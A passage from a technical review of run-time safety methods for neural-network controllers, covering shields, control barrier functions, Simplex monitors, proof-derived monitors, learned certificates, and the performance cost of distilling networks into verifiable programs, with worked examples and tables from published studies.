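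A replacement shield can also protect a network that has finished training. The network needs no information about the shield, which is convenient if the developers can't retrain it. However, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield may force the machine into safe but inefficient behaviour in dangerous situations. Most such shields wait until the network is about to take an unsafe action, and by then the good alternatives may be gone. For example, if a robot's network always heads for a narrow gap that the shield blocks as too risky, the robot may reach the gap each time and only then have to find another route.

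### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Games work best when the machine has a short list of actions and a manageable number of states. Speeds, angles and voltages vary continuously, so engineers usually describe their safe region with a function instead. A barrier certificate h for a machine under a fixed fallback has to meet three conditions:

- h(x) is negative in every unsafe state x.
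- h(x) is zero or positive in every permitted starting state.
- Wherever h(x) = 0, the fallback's action keeps h from decreasing.

Since h changes continuously, it would have to reach zero before becoming negative, and the third condition prevents it from decreasing further. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this result to Nagumo's theorem, which also requires the functions involved to be sufficiently smooth.

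A control barrier function doesn't depend on a fixed fallback. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, it certifies that a suitable controller exists. In every state where h(x) is zero or positive, at least one available action u must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes if the machine carries out u, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero.

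A filter uses this condition to check the network's actions. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the network's proposal among the available actions that satisfy the condition. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged.

The rover from the previous section can brake at up to 5 m/s² and needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. With a gap of g metres, a suitable function is h = g − v²/10, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If the rover accelerates at a, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate v·a/5, so dh/dt = −v − v·a/5. The condition then becomes

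a ≤ 5·(α·h/v − 1)

Full braking (a = −5) always satisfies this, so a permitted action always exists. The table below shows the filter's output at 10 m/s with α = 1 per second, when the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Filter's output (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 12 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
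| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The Simplex monitor let the same rover accelerate until the gap was about 11.4 metres and then braked fully. At this speed, the filter starts to intervene gently at 24 metres. Hobbs and colleagues list such smooth, small corrections among the reasons run-time safety systems have become popular. With α = 10, the filter would not intervene until 11.4 metres, so α determines how early and how gradually the rover slows down.

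The filter changes the action as little as possible, but the smallest change may not be the least harmful to the task. If a network's output would make a car overtake at high speed, the closest permitted action might be the same steering at a lower speed, even if not overtaking at all would be better. The guarantee also depends on the condition holding at every instant, so a computer that updates the action ten times a second needs an extra margin for the time between updates.

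Finding h is as difficult here as in barrier-based Simplex. If polynomials describe the machine's motion, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for h automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues describe the amount of computation it requires as moderate to high.

### Predictive shielding

A predictive shield tests every action by simulating the fallback, as some Simplex monitors do. Each simulation establishes the safety of only one path, so the shield has to simulate the fallback again if the machine returns to a similar state.

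In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues avoid repeating this work by storing proofs. Before the machine starts, their tool computes the states that the fallback can reach from a small set of starting states, continuing until it finds no new ones. If none of these states is unsafe, the fallback will stay safe forever from any of them. When the advanced controller later proposes an action that would leave this set, the tool tries to prove that the fallback would also be safe from the new states. If it succeeds, it adds them to the set, along with all the states the fallback could reach from them.

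They demonstrated this on two connected water tanks. The initial proof covered starting levels between 0.35 and 0.45 metres in one tank and between 0.25 and 0.35 metres in the other. Over 500 control periods, the recoverable set grew in different directions for three advanced controllers, depending on where each took the water levels. Fewer new proofs should be needed as the set grows to cover the states that the controller normally reaches.

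Maderbacher and colleagues also point out that many papers on the Simplex architecture assume the fallback has been verified. This is a strong assumption, because a proof for unlimited time requires the computed set to stop growing, and accumulated errors can prevent the tool from showing that it has stopped.

### Learned certificates

Engineers can also train a second neural network to serve as the barrier certificate. Although neural networks are hard to verify, this one may be small enough for existing verifiers, even if the controller is huge, because it only has to tell safe states from unsafe ones under a simple fallback.

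Training alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate. Manganaris and colleagues note that the chosen type of network may be unable to represent one, and that training examines only a finite sample of states. The usual remedy is to alternate between training and verification. If the verifier finds a state that breaks one of the conditions, the state becomes a new training example.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves this process by searching for whole regions of violations instead of isolated examples. Its certificates are neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The verifier must prove that the certified region contains no unsafe state and that the fallback keeps the system inside it. At run time, the shield follows the Simplex switching rule, with the certified region as the recoverable set,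 and the same induction proves it safe.

The verifier checks these conditions for a neural network that approximates how the machine moves under the fallback, so the proof applies to the machine only if the approximation is exact throughout the certified region. Clement and colleagues say a larger safety margin could absorb the approximation error, but their verified conditions don't include one.

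They tested a certificate on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a steering delay, disturbances and randomly placed obstacles. A conventional path-following controller collided in all five runs when used alone. The fallback alone collided in four, and the shielded system in none. The proof doesn't rule out the fallback's collisions, because it applies only inside the certified region and assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant. The shielded car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified region. This braking, which the proof doesn't cover, may partly explain why the shielded car never collided. On average, the shield overrode the path-following controller in 58% of steps. A physical car with the same certificate later drove round six obstacles on a track it hadn't been tested on before.

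### Monitors derived from a proof

A monitor can be wrong even if the theory behind it is right. An engineer might copy a formula incorrectly or forget that the rover keeps moving between checks. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces this risk by deriving the monitor from the safety proof.

Engineers begin with a hybrid program, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with equations for continuous motion. A hybrid program for the rover could repeat two steps forever:

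1. Choose full braking, or choose any acceleration a between −5 and 2 m/s² that passes a safety test.
2. Let the rover move for up to 0.1 seconds, with the gap shrinking at rate v and the speed changing at rate a, until it stops or the time is up.

They then use a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to prove that the gap never becomes negative, however many times the steps repeat. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every repetition. Here the invariant is g ≥ v²/10, which also defines the rover's recoverable set.

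The program in the proof is not the neural network. It describes a range of permitted choices, and the network's command is safe if it falls within that range. ModelPlex therefore starts from the question of whether the program could have produced the observed command in the observed state. It then applies logical rules to remove the program's steps from this question until only arithmetic is left. For the rover, unless it stops within the period, the result is that a command other than full braking must satisfy

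g ≥ 0.1·v + 0.005·a + (v + 0.1·a)²/10

At 10 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the right-hand side is 11.414 metres, as in the earlier calculation. Each step of the derivation is a proof step, so an algebra mistake can't go unnoticed.

ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks whether the motion itself, as measured at successive moments, fits the model's equations. If the rover brakes on ice and slows less than the model predicts, the check fails. The monitor can then trigger an emergency response, although the original proof no longer guarantees that the response will work.

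The trusted part of KeYmaera X consists of a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, which checks every proof, and an external program that solves arithmetic problems. But ModelPlex produces a formula over exact real numbers, while the rover's processor has limited precision. A programmer or compiler could introduce an error when turning the formula into software for that processor.

VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, extends the proof to the machine code. It replaces each real number with an interval that is certain to contain it. If the gap is between 11.40 and 11.42 metres and the rover needs 11.414, the comparison is undecided, so the software treats the command as unsafe. A proof in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, shows that any command that passes the interval test also passes the exact one. VeriPhy then uses CakeML, a compiler proved to produce machine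 code that behaves like the source program. The final software carries out an untrusted controller's command if it passes the test, and otherwise carries out a command from a verified fallback.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting software on a commercially available robot. Engineers still have to trust the theorem provers, the links between them, the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and the hardware. They also have to trust that the physical model is accurate, although the motion monitor can detect some departures from it.

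### NASA's verified switching logic

ModelPlex starts from a proof about one particular system. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues instead proved a general rule for the Simplex architecture that engineers can apply to different unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). They used Plaidypvs, a tool for reasoning about hybrid programs inside the theorem prover PVS. Plaidypvs can handle programs with undefined parts, so the advanced controller can remain a black box.

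The rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three claims:

- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the advanced controller in charge is true or the fallback can already take over safely.
- While the advanced controller is in charge, the system remains safe, and the fallback can take over safely whenever the monitor's condition becomes false.
- Once the fallback takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

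A version of the rule that lets the advanced controller regain control adds a fourth claim, that the monitor's condition is true again when control returns.

The rule takes into account that a monitor only checks the system at intervals of up to τ seconds. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along a street, each at no more than speed V. If they get too close, the fallback moves one of them sideways with acceleration A until they are D metres apart sideways, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while the gap between them is greater than

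D + 2V·(τ + √(2D/A))

For example, with V = 15 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and D = 18 metres, the sideways movement takes 3 seconds. The gap must be greater than 123 metres if the monitor checks every half second, and greater than 138 metres if it checks once a second, so the fallback takes over earlier when the monitor checks less often.

In another example, a drone follows a second drone and must not get too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it holds only if τ is at most the difference between the highest and lowest permitted speeds divided by the maximum braking rate. Simulations that all used a fast monitor could easily have missed this requirement.

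A third example keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular area. The fallback turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies it straight there. The outer ring where the fallback controls the aircraft must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius.

These proofs cover mathematical models of the monitor and the aircraft, and they hold for any advanced controller that respects the speed limits. They don't cover the flight software, so engineers have to trust their own translation of the switching condition into code. They also have to trust the theorem prover. The street example assumes that the oncoming drone flies straight. If both drones dodged to the same side, they could collide even though the proof is correct.

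### How the computing cost grows

The amount of computation needed to construct these tests depends mainly on how many variables the safety model contains. Manganaris and colleagues note that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the traditional method for computing safe regions of continuous systems, divides the state space into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with six needs a trillion, and a quadrotor model with 12 would need 10^24.

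Learned certificates avoid the grid. The table gives Clement and colleagues' average results for five systems. In the share of safe states certified, a state counts as safe if the fallback, starting from it, remained safe for 100 simulated steps.

| System | State variables | Safe states certified | Final verification | Training and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
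| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 52 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Racing car | 4 | 62% | 9 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% | 5 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 70 seconds | 29 minutes |

The computing time doesn't rise steadily with the number of variables, partly because some systems have simpler equations of motion than others. A larger drawback is that the certificate can be too restrictive. For the balanced pole, it leaves out more than half of the states from which the fallback would have been safe, so a shield based on it would often intervene unnecessarily. A system with six variables is also still small.

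The time needed to solve a safety game can rise very suddenly. Bloem and colleagues computed shields for combinations of rules governing access to a shared data connection on a chip. One combination, with 12 specification states and 6 input and output signals, took 0.1 seconds, but their tool hadn't finished after an hour on another with 12 states and 10 signals. They don't expect this to matter much in practice because the critical rules for most systems are few and simple.

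That expectation depends on whether engineers can leave most of the machine out of the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' car moved through an area of 480 × 480 pixels, but its shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The program computed this shield in two seconds. In *Seaquest*, the network had to interpret the whole screen, while the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. The researchers read these values from the game's simulator, which engineers couldn't do with a real submarine.

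Uncertain perception adds to the computation a shield requires. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses an image classifier that may return several possible answers, and its shield needs a list of safe actions for every set of answers. With 10 classes there are 1,023 such sets, and with 30 there are more than a billion. The paper therefore suggests computing the shield's response only for sets that occur during operation.

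Some shields also take a lot of computing time, because they repeat their calculations every time the machine approaches the same obstacle. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares this with repairing the certificate once for each new obstacle and then reusing it. In 200 runs of one test, shielding took a total of 573 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs, while repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in all of them. Repair did better here because the obstacles stayed in place. On a busy pavement, where people keep moving, a repaired certificate might be out of date before the robot could use it again.

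## How much performance does full distillation lose?

Monitors and shields would be unnecessary if engineers could turn the whole network into a program and prove that program correct. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for doing this, as a way to keep control of artificial general intelligence. Under its plan, a neural network learns a skill, AI tools extract what it learned as ordinary code, a computer proves that the code meets a specification, and the developers discard the network.

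### The argument for discarding the network

The plan depends on four premises:

- A network is better than other software at learning a skill, but not at carrying it out afterwards.
- AI can extract what a network has learned as code that is simple enough to verify.
- People, with help from AI, can write down what the code has to do.
- AI can find a proof that the code does it, and a simple program can check the proof.

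The premise about learning is based on the fact that a small change to a neural network's parameters makes a small change to its behaviour, so a training algorithm can improve the network step by step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such gradual changes to guide it. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit" from switching to verified software.

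A neural network is already a program made of multiplications and additions, so a developer could copy it into Python without losing any performance, but the copy would be as hard to verify as the network. The plan needs a program that performs as well as the network and is simple enough to prove things about. Whether such a program exists for a given skill and whether AI can find it are empirical questions, as are how far people can specify what they want and how often AI can find the proofs. The only settled part is that proofs are easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

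Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of the plan don't exist yet. They also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can write down everything it knows, which some researchers think would be too late. Their alternative is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network from its parameters and activity.

### Decision trees

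Researchers were already replacing networks on small control tasks several years earlier. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turn a network into a decision tree, a flowchart of tests such as "is the ball more than 12 units from the left edge?" in which every path ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its action in each state.
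2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a tree on this set.
4. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the old ones, repeat from step 2, and finally keep the best tree.

VIPER has to run the tree because a tree's small mistakes lead to states the network never visits. Giving more weight to states where mistakes matter most keeps the tree small. In Atari Pong, for instance, the paddle's position matters little while the ball is flying away. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score in the game, while a version without the weighting needed 7,967.

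The network also had a perfect score, so the tree lost nothing. The same was true in a toy version of Pong (with a 31-node tree) and in balancing a pole on a cart (with a three-node tree). On half-cheetah, a simulated running body, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

The proofs cover less than these scores might suggest. Bastani and colleagues proved that their final tree never loses at toy Pong. For Atari Pong they had no model of the game's motion, so they could prove only that small changes to a given state wouldn't change the tree's action. They proved that the pole stays up for ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the motion. For half-cheetah they reported only the reward.

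### Programmatic reinforcement learning

A tree with thousands of nodes is hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on smaller trees, points out that people can't follow a deep VIPER tree's calculations. Programmatic reinforcement learning searches for short programs in a language that engineers design for the task.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the car-racing simulator TORCS. Its programs switch between PID controllers, which compute an action from the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the recent sum of that gap, and the gap's rate of change. Engineers first write a template, called a sketch, that fixes the program's general form. The search algorithm, NDPS, then tries short programs that fit the sketch and tunes their numbers until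 their outputs resemble the network's. One resulting program controls the accelerator using two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.

The program took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, 13% longer than the network's 54.3. On the harder track it took 158.9 seconds, 45% longer than the network's 109.7. Without a network to imitate, the search produced a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, and after 12 hours it had found no program that could finish the harder track. This supports the premise that networks are especially good at learning. The researchers proved limits on how abruptly the program changes its acceleration and steering, but not that the car stays on the track.

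In a follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) called the lost performance the distillation gap. They suspected that the gap is large partly because the network learns behaviour that no short program can express. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a simple program and trains a network to make small corrections to it. It then finds a new program that imitates the corrected behaviour, and repeats the process. The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that ended in a crash in brackets. A dash means that more than half the runs crashed.

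| Track | Network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | – (68%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | – (92%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

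The performance loss depends heavily on the method and the kind of program. On the three tracks where the network usually finished, NDPS programs were 37% to 62% slower than the network, and PROPEL programs were 19% to 46% slower. PROPEL's trees were faster than the network on two of these tracks and 9% slower on the third.

However, the network was a weak baseline because it often failed to learn the task at all. PROPEL also started from a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. When it started from a trained network instead, it too failed on several tracks.

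### Turning small networks into Python

VIPER and NDPS imitate a network's outputs, while MIPS analyzes its internals, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Tegmark helped develop MIPS. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state between items.

For binary addition, the network reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time. Its internal states formed four tight clusters, as expected if it were storing two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the four clusters with two bits, tabulates how each state follows from the last, and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. The resulting Python program uses one bit for the current digit of the answer and the other for the carry. The researchers then proved, partly by hand, that the program adds any two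 binary numbers correctly, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks on which a network reached 100% accuracy, so for the other 30 the network worked but the extraction failed. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

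Some failures came from noise, because a few wrong entries in the table can prevent MIPS from finding a formula. Others came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states. For example, MIPS failed to extract programs that track the largest number so far or check whether brackets match. Programs for these tasks are easy to write, so the failures reflect the difficulty of extracting them from a network.

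### Results from 2025 and 2026

Language models have made it much easier to find good control programs. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, a 2025 paper, uses a language model to write programs and revise them based on their observed behavior. On two standard control tasks, the programs performed comparably to neural policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

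In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote programs to play six Atari games. On all six, the programs beat networks trained with PPO for 100,000 steps. On three of them, *Space Invaders*, *Asterix* and *Fishing Derby*, the programs also beat networks trained for 20 million steps. This is good evidence that a program can match a network on some fairly complex tasks. But the programs weren't extracted from trained networks, so the results are weak evidence about whether extraction works.

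Progress on extraction has come partly from training networks that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models whose training forces most of their weights (the parameters that connect their units) to zero. To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed everything the model didn't need for it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models can be explained on their own, which is much rarer in ordinary models.

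A model of a given size becomes easier to read but performs worse as more of its weights become zero. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, so developers can recover some of the lost performance by increasing the size. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that training takes substantially more computation than usual and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult; large language models have many billions. Verifying a readable circuit also still requires someone to state what it should do and prove that it does it.

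### When programs generalise better or are easier to repair

In the 2018 racing experiments, the networks crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the programs finished every one. If programs had this advantage in general, it might justify slower laps.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with less reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track, and most of these also finished both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. But they were slower than the program on the training track, averaging 77 seconds a lap compared with 61. On the harder training track the new networks were faster than the program, but only four of 15 learned to complete it.

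Networks also did better when given less information. In earlier work on grid puzzles, programs received only the adjacent cells as input, while some networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave networks the limited view plus a record of their last action. After training on small grids, these networks scored perfectly on four of five puzzles on a 100 × 100 grid, compared with two for the earlier programs.

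Programs clearly outperformed neural policies in a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a program that solved mazes of any size using breadth-first search, which explores nearby cells before distant ones. Neural policies scored about 0.1 out of 1. The comparison was not quite fair, because breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

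The case that distillation makes repair easier is stronger. VIPER's tree for toy Pong had a perfect score in 50 test games, but a solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it had others.

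### What causes the gap

Some of the gap comes from the language the program is written in. Suppose the paddle in Pong should move left whenever the ball is to its left. A program that can subtract one position from the other needs only one test. A decision tree that compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold can only approximate this rule. On a screen 30 units wide, it could divide the paddle's positions into 15 strips and use a different threshold for the ball in each. This takes 29 tests and can be wrong only when the ball is within one unit of the paddle. If the action depended on six numbers and the tree divided the range of each into 15 parts, it would have more than 11 million combinations to cover.

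A richer language avoids this problem but gives the search algorithm far more programs to consider. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch from their 2018 system, it found no program that could finish a lap on either track. Engineers can narrow the search by building their own knowledge into the language, but this works only if they know roughly what a good program looks like. Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that make good use of more data and computation tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge. Full distillation is therefore likely to lose more performance on tasks that people can't describe well.

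Simple programs may still be good enough for safety. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which a linear controller could make a robot stand up but not walk efficiently. The paper's distilled program runs beside the network instead of replacing it.

Perception is a harder obstacle. In Atari Pong, VIPER imitated a network that worked from images, but its tree received seven numbers that the researchers had extracted from those images. The 2018 racing programs also used only sensor readings. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable, because most proofs need a model written in such variables anyway. Proofs about monitors need one too, but a monitor needs only the few variables in its safety rule, while a program that replaces the whole network needs all the information the task requires. If engineers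 use a second network to extract this information from camera images, the system still contains a neural network, and the proof depends on that network being right.

### Verified code written by AI

AI can now write both a program and the proof that it is correct. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, AI writes the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms that the proof is valid. Tegmark reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In a further test of 4,006 Lean tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model solved 38% and nine models together solved 42%.

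Success rates are higher when the code already exists and AI only has to supply the missing hints for its proof. Tegmark says the rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every program that at least one model could verify, and the best single model reached 89%. All these rates come from models available in 2025, so current models probably do better.

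These tests all start from a specification. The complete specification for a sorting program is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a good translation. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves name translation as a task on which trained networks outperform anything people know how to code. AI could write a translation program and prove that it never crashes, but the proof wouldn't show that the translations are good.

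Developers can sometimes measure good performance instead of specifying it. They could have AI write thousands of racing programs, keep those with the fastest laps, and prove only that the car stays on the track. *Code to Control* suggests that searching for high-scoring programs already works for some games. Full distillation is therefore becoming more competitive on tasks with a reliable score and a short list of measured inputs. On those tasks, developers may not need to extract anything from a network.

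For other abilities, Tegmark relies on a conjecture that more intelligent networks can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. Cats can't do this at all, and people can do it for a modest fraction of what they know. Recognising a face would be a better test of the conjecture than Tegmark's example, an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. People can already write orbital mechanics as equations, but they can't write down how they recognise faces, even though they do it easily. None of the experiments described here tests the conjecture on such an ability.

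AI-written proofs also make the hybrid design cheaper. A monitor and a braking fallback have short specifications, which suits vericoding well.

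## Does the hybrid keep the performance that distillation loses?

A program that replaces a network has to do the whole job, while a fallback only has to keep the machine safe for as long as it is in control. The hybrid should therefore perform better than the program alone. How much better depends on how often the monitor takes control away from the network and on what each takeover costs. The share of performance kept puts the result into one number:

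(hybrid − program alone) / (network alone − program alone)

If a network steadies a machine in 10 seconds, a program in 20 and the hybrid in 12, the hybrid keeps 80% of the network's advantage over the program. At 100%, the checked core doesn't reduce performance at all. At 0%, the hybrid does no better than the program alone, so engineers could discard the network.

Few studies measure all three quantities. In those that do, the share ranges from about 13% to 100%. It was 100% in Damare and colleagues' microgrids under normal conditions, because their monitor never switched away from the trained network.

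### A program that guards the network it imitates

The early evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose 2019 tool derives both the fallback and its recoverable set with the network as a guide. One of their examples is a pendulum that has to stay upright. The tool works in four steps:

1. It starts from a template in which the action is a weighted sum of the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity, with both weights at zero.
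2. It runs this program in simulation and compares each action with what the network would have done in the same state. It nudges the weights at random and keeps moving them in the direction that brings the two closer, with a large penalty for unsafe states. For the pendulum it arrived at −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.
3. It searches for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial, to mark out a region that the program never leaves.
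4. If it finds none, it shrinks the set of starting states around one example until the search succeeds. It then picks a starting state that the proof doesn't yet cover and adds a second program for it, and so on until every starting state has a program.

The shield then follows the Simplex switching rule, with the proved region as the recoverable set, so the induction proof covers the network and program together as well as the program alone. The proof applies to a model that advances in fixed time steps and, for the pendulum, approximates the true equations with polynomials.

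Zhu and colleagues then simulated 15 systems for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each system needed to reach a steady state. The shielded network needed fewer steps than the program on all 15. For a self-driving car, it averaged 145.9 steps and the program 513.6. For a motor, the difference was much smaller, at 11.9 steps against 12.2.

They give no such figure for the network without its shield, so in general the share of performance kept can't be calculated. For seven of the systems, including the motor, the share is 100%, because the shield never intervened and so left the network's performance unchanged. These systems provide little evidence of how much performance is lost by making a network safe, though, since the network didn't fail on them even without a shield.

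For the other eight, the figures do set a minimum share. No network can settle in fewer than zero steps, so using zero as the network-alone figure in the formula gives the lowest share that the other two figures allow, provided the network alone is faster than the program.

| System | Shielded network (steps) | Program alone (steps) | Interventions in 1,000 runs | Lowest possible share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
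| Quadcopter | 7.2 | 9.8 | 185 | 27% |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 58.6 | 65 | 25% |
| Cart-pole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 1,799 | 64% |
| Self-driving | 145.9 | 513.6 | 236 | 72% |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 643.5 | 64 | 42% |
| Four-car platoon | 7.6 | 9.6 | 8 | 21% |
| Eight-car platoon | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1,080 | 31% |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 93,703 | 39% |

The true shares are probably much higher. In the four-car platoon, at least 992 of the 1,000 runs contained no intervention, so in those runs the shielded network behaved exactly as it would have alone. The picture is less clear for the oscillator, whose network violated the safety limit in 371 of 1,000 unshielded runs. Zhu and colleagues say that the shield trades performance for safety there. A fair measure of that network's performance alone would also require a rule for counting the runs in which it failed.

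A shield can intervene often without being overcautious. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row, and all of those interventions were necessary. In the oscillator, 74% of the interventions were necessary.

A more permissive shield takes more computing. Higher-degree polynomials can follow the edge of the safe region more closely. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, the same change cut interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the eight-car platoon, the tool found no degree-8 polynomial within two hours.

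### A shield that gave up most of the advantage

In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) tested the network alone, the program alone and the shielded network on eight simulated systems. On average, the network reached a steady state in 13.3 steps, the program in 25.1, and the shielded network in 23.6. The shielded network was therefore 1.5 steps faster than the program, which is about 13% of the unshielded network's 11.8-step advantage.

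This contradicts the 2019 results. The missing figure for the unshielded network can't explain the contradiction, because even the lowest possible shares for the self-driving car and the cart-pole are far above 13%. The two tools differ in ways that probably affect the results.

Aegis, the tool that Shi and colleagues built, calculates what a simple linear fallback would do and switches to it if the network's action differs by more than a threshold, which is 0.59 for one quadcopter. This adds less than half as much computing time as the 2019 shields, but Aegis doesn't check where an action leads. A network that settles a machine twice as fast as a linear controller must sometimes act very differently from it, most likely at the start, when the machine is far from its target. A rule that limits this difference may block the actions that make the network fast. The 2019 rule instead allows any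 action that keeps the machine inside the proved region.

The fallbacks also have different aims. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the network, so a takeover should change the machine's course only slightly. Shi and colleagues avoided imitation because the network itself may be unsafe, and tuned their fallback for reward and safety.

The measurements may not be comparable. Both studies include self-driving and cart-pole systems, but the 2019 shielded networks needed 146 and 681 steps to reach a steady state on these. If the unshielded networks in the later study average 13.3 steps over eight systems, none can have needed more than 107. The researchers must have used different networks, different versions of the systems or a different criterion for a steady state.

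The low share is even more surprising because Aegis rarely intervened. It averaged 313 interventions in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or one in every 16,000 steps, fewer than the 473 that Shi and colleagues counted for the 2019 method on the same systems. At least two-thirds of the runs must have had no intervention. If the settling times come from the same runs, each intervention delayed the machine by about 33 steps on average, longer than the program needed for the whole job. Perhaps a few very slow runs raised the average, or perhaps the researchers measured settling times under other conditions. The 13% therefore suggests that even a rarely used shield can greatly reduce performance, but it is a weak basis for predicting the effect of another shield.

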